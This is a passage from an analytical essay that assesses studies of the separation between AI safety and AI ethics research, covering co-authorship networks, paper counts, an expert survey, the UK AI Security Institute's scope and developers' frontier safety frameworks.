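which is the published result. So the calculation seems to have placed everybody in one of two camps, including people with mixed records, who make up 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors in the network. (It leaves out anyone with a single paper.)

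Researchers still tend to collaborate within their own field. If these collaborations had formed at random, only about half would have been within one field. The method exaggerates this tendency because co-authors share at least one paper, and that paper helps determine which field each of them is assigned to. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks in which they had randomly shuffled the labels, but this test does not remove the problem.

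The same comparison weakens their claim that contact between the fields is unusually fragile. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest co-author chains linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of the dependence on a few people is a feature of academic co-authorship in general, where a few prolific researchers connect everyone else.

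Their results on distance are also mixed. Within five steps of co-authorship, 23.6 per cent of safety–safety pairs are connected, compared with 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs and 15.0 per cent of ethics–ethics pairs. The cross-field figure is below the 21.5 per cent expected with shuffled labels, but it is slightly above the figure for ethics–ethics pairs, so on this measure ethics looks loosely connected rather than closed.

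### Which papers mention harm to people?

Silva and Oduro's study was much broader, covering 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Language models classified each paper as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning based on its title and abstract. A later step removed papers in which ethics or safety was only a side topic.

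The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent), overtaking ethics, which had 1,213 papers in 2025. The number of ethics papers grew at about the same pace as the conferences.

Only 11.3 per cent of safety abstracts mentioned any harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 77.8 per cent of ethics abstracts.

A good part of this gap follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, so most ethics abstracts would be expected to mention such harms. They defined safety narrowly, as work on highly capable systems that might be misaligned, misused or beyond control, because developers' safety policies use the word that way. They assigned each paper to only one class. Methods for learning from private data went to ethics, as did studies of social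 bias in language models unless they treated bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. A researcher who regards dialect prejudice as both unfair and a failure of alignment could therefore add a paper on it to only one of the two totals.

The boundary between safety and ethics can be odd in privacy research. Extracting training data, such as a phone number, from a large language model counts as safety work, while training a model with differential privacy to keep it from leaking the same data counts as ethics work.

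One of their rules matters less than it might seem. An abstract that mentions only catastrophic risk does not count as mentioning social harm, which could make researchers trying to prevent mass deaths look indifferent to people. But only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about biological risk, dangerous capabilities, scheming or the control of untrustworthy systems. Nearly three quarters were about interpretability, training for alignment, or red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Most safety papers at these conferences describe what a model does and leave out whom it affects, whether the danger is large or small. (The picture might differ in preprints and company reports.)

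Silva and Oduro also compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for papers that appear in both studies.

| Label from Roytburg and Miller | Papers | Silva and Oduro: ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |

(A further 344 papers on explainability are not shown.)

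The two teams largely agree on what counts as ethics, but Silva and Oduro accept only about a quarter of what the other team calls safety. Roytburg and Miller count robustness and uncertainty as safety, much as the 2021 agenda did. Anyone who cites either study on how safety research treats people should therefore say which definition of safety it uses.

Better evidence of separation comes from 254 papers focused on race. The model recorded which vocabulary each abstract used for the harm, regardless of the paper's class. Only three abstracts used the language of safety. The rest included studies showing that toxicity filters and alignment training can disadvantage speakers of African American English. Their abstracts described these side effects of safety measures in the language of ethics.

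Silva and Oduro conclude that the difference between catastrophe and bias is who is harmed. The count is compatible with that explanation, but it can't establish why people chose their words. "Bias" and "discrimination" are the normal words for racial harm, so a researcher might use them without meaning to exclude that harm from safety.

Neither fairness nor privacy is a marginal topic in machine learning. Fairness and discrimination account for 42 per cent of the ethics papers, and privacy and surveillance for 23 per cent. About two thirds of all ethics papers appeared at the general machine learning and language conferences, where nearly all the safety papers also appeared, so researchers from both fields could attend each other's talks. At NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest of these conferences, almost half of the ethics papers concerned privacy.

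### Fairness and privacy in a survey of experts

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate the importance of technical work on the reliability and security of AI. The survey covered 105 sub-areas in 20 categories, including six sub-areas under fairness and five under privacy. The 53 people who responded chose the categories they knew.

Raters scored each sub-area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The importance score measured how strongly they agreed that a solution would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic losses. The tractability score measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. A sub-area's "promise" was its average importance score multiplied by its average tractability score.

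None of the 11 fairness and privacy sub-areas is among the 52 with the highest promise. The ranking omits 29 sub-areas that received two or fewer ratings on either question, so a sub-area may be missing because experts rated it poorly or because too few rated it. O'Brien and colleagues warned that views on privacy and fairness might be underrepresented because many of their respondents were machine learning academics.

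They had spread their invitations fairly evenly across the categories, so the imbalance came mostly from who replied. Fairness and privacy researchers may have felt that a survey about mass deaths and billion-dollar losses wasn't meant for them. That would itself be a sign of separation, but with so few respondents the imbalance could also be due to chance. Even the top-ranked sub-area, on forecasting new abilities as models grow, got its perfect importance score from just three people.

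Fairness failures could in principle meet the threshold for severe harm. Software that passed over sick patients across a whole country could plausibly contribute to more than 100 deaths. But respondents would have had to connect fairness to deaths themselves, whereas the connection is obvious for biological weapons, which came second.

Work on values did better than work on fairness, as it had in the 2021 agenda. Four people rated "Manage conflicts between different values", which came tenth. Choosing between incompatible fairness criteria is an example of managing such a conflict.

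### Governments and the International AI Safety Reports

When the British government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it said the institute would explore risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

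This is the clearest exclusion of fairness by any public body discussed here, and it goes further than the agendas, which at least expressed support for work on the subject. Severity alone does not explain the new scope, which includes fraud, because most fraud is not catastrophic. But fraud fits the word "security" better than bias from a badly chosen proxy does, because it is a crime with a perpetrator. The government also mentioned bias alongside freedom of speech, which suggests that it saw both as politically contentious. It did not explicitly exclude privacy.

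International reports have been more inclusive. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which Dobbe found too technical, listed bias and privacy among its risks and put bias in the same group as loss of control. Roytburg and Miller cite the same report as largely neglecting bias and fairness. That is hard to reconcile with its separate entry on bias, unless they mean that the report gives bias too little attention compared with other risks.

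The 2026 edition keeps the three broad groups of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which can include both bias and privacy. But these headings would look the same if an edition gave either subject only one sentence, so they are weaker evidence than the 2025 list of risks. Silva and Oduro describe their definition of safety as narrower than the report's.

### Frontier safety frameworks

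A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on the dangers of its most advanced models. It typically names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold, and commits the developer to safeguards if a model reaches it.

According to Silva and Oduro, these frameworks focus on the same three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination. A model could serve black users much worse than white users in housing or employment without triggering any safeguards.

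They report two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere's covers harm in ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. Neither description includes a commitment to withhold a discriminatory model, but both companies address discrimination in the same document as weapons.

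A defender of the usual approach could say that thresholds exist for harms that nobody can undo. A company can retrain a biased model after complaints, but it can't retrieve instructions for a pathogen once somebody has them. Developers can also test whether a model knows how to make a weapon without knowing who its customers will be, whereas the harm from dialect prejudice depends on whether a customer uses the model to write poems or choose tenants.

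These are good reasons for different thresholds and responses, but less convincing reasons for having no threshold at all. Someone wrongly refused a home can't always be compensated, and developers know that customers use language models to screen people. A developer could test a model on a few common high-stakes uses and set a maximum gap between groups, like the limit on the ratio of risks that Varshney and Alemzadeh proposed in 2016. If the gap exceeded that maximum, the safeguard could be a ban on those uses until the developer narrowed the gap. The developer could still sell the model for other uses.

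### Did the agendas cause the separation?

The studies give good evidence that safety and ethics researchers mostly write separately and use different terms, but very little evidence about where the separation came from. The earliest ethics papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected are from 2018, and the other two counts start in 2020, so none of them can be used to compare the fields before and after the 2016 paper. Fairness researchers began holding their own workshops in 2014, before either agenda existed.

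Timing also makes it hard to measure the 2021 agenda's influence. Silva and Oduro found that safety papers increased most sharply between 2023 and 2024, after chatbots had become popular and companies had new reasons to study how users break them. The agenda may have helped some researchers choose a topic, but a graph of total papers can't separate its influence from ChatGPT's.

There is one direct sign of influence, in how researchers define the two fields. Roytburg and Miller took their safety keywords from surveys organised around the five problems in the 2016 paper. They put fairness and data privacy on the ethics list and told their language model to treat both subjects as ethics. Ten years on, researchers who want to bring the fields together still sort papers much as Amodei and colleagues sorted problems. This makes the study circular as a test of the agenda's effects, because it uses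 the agenda's boundary to measure how far apart the two sides are.

To show that the agendas shaped the British institute's scope or a company's framework, one would want a draft or memo showing that staff relied on them when deciding what to leave out. A similar list of dangers isn't enough, since ministers and companies have their own reasons to worry about weapons and hackers.

Comparing privacy with security could help show whether agendas steer a field. The 2021 agenda included security but not privacy, although both subjects appeared at the same conferences. If they do, safety papers should have begun to cite security research more after 2021, while their citations of privacy research changed less. Attacks and defences against them now make up a large part of safety research in Silva and Oduro's count. But Silva and Oduro classified attacks on language models as safety and privacy-preserving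 training as ethics, so their count can't show whether the agenda had this effect. A fair test would track citations from several years before 2021 without deciding in advance which field privacy belongs to.
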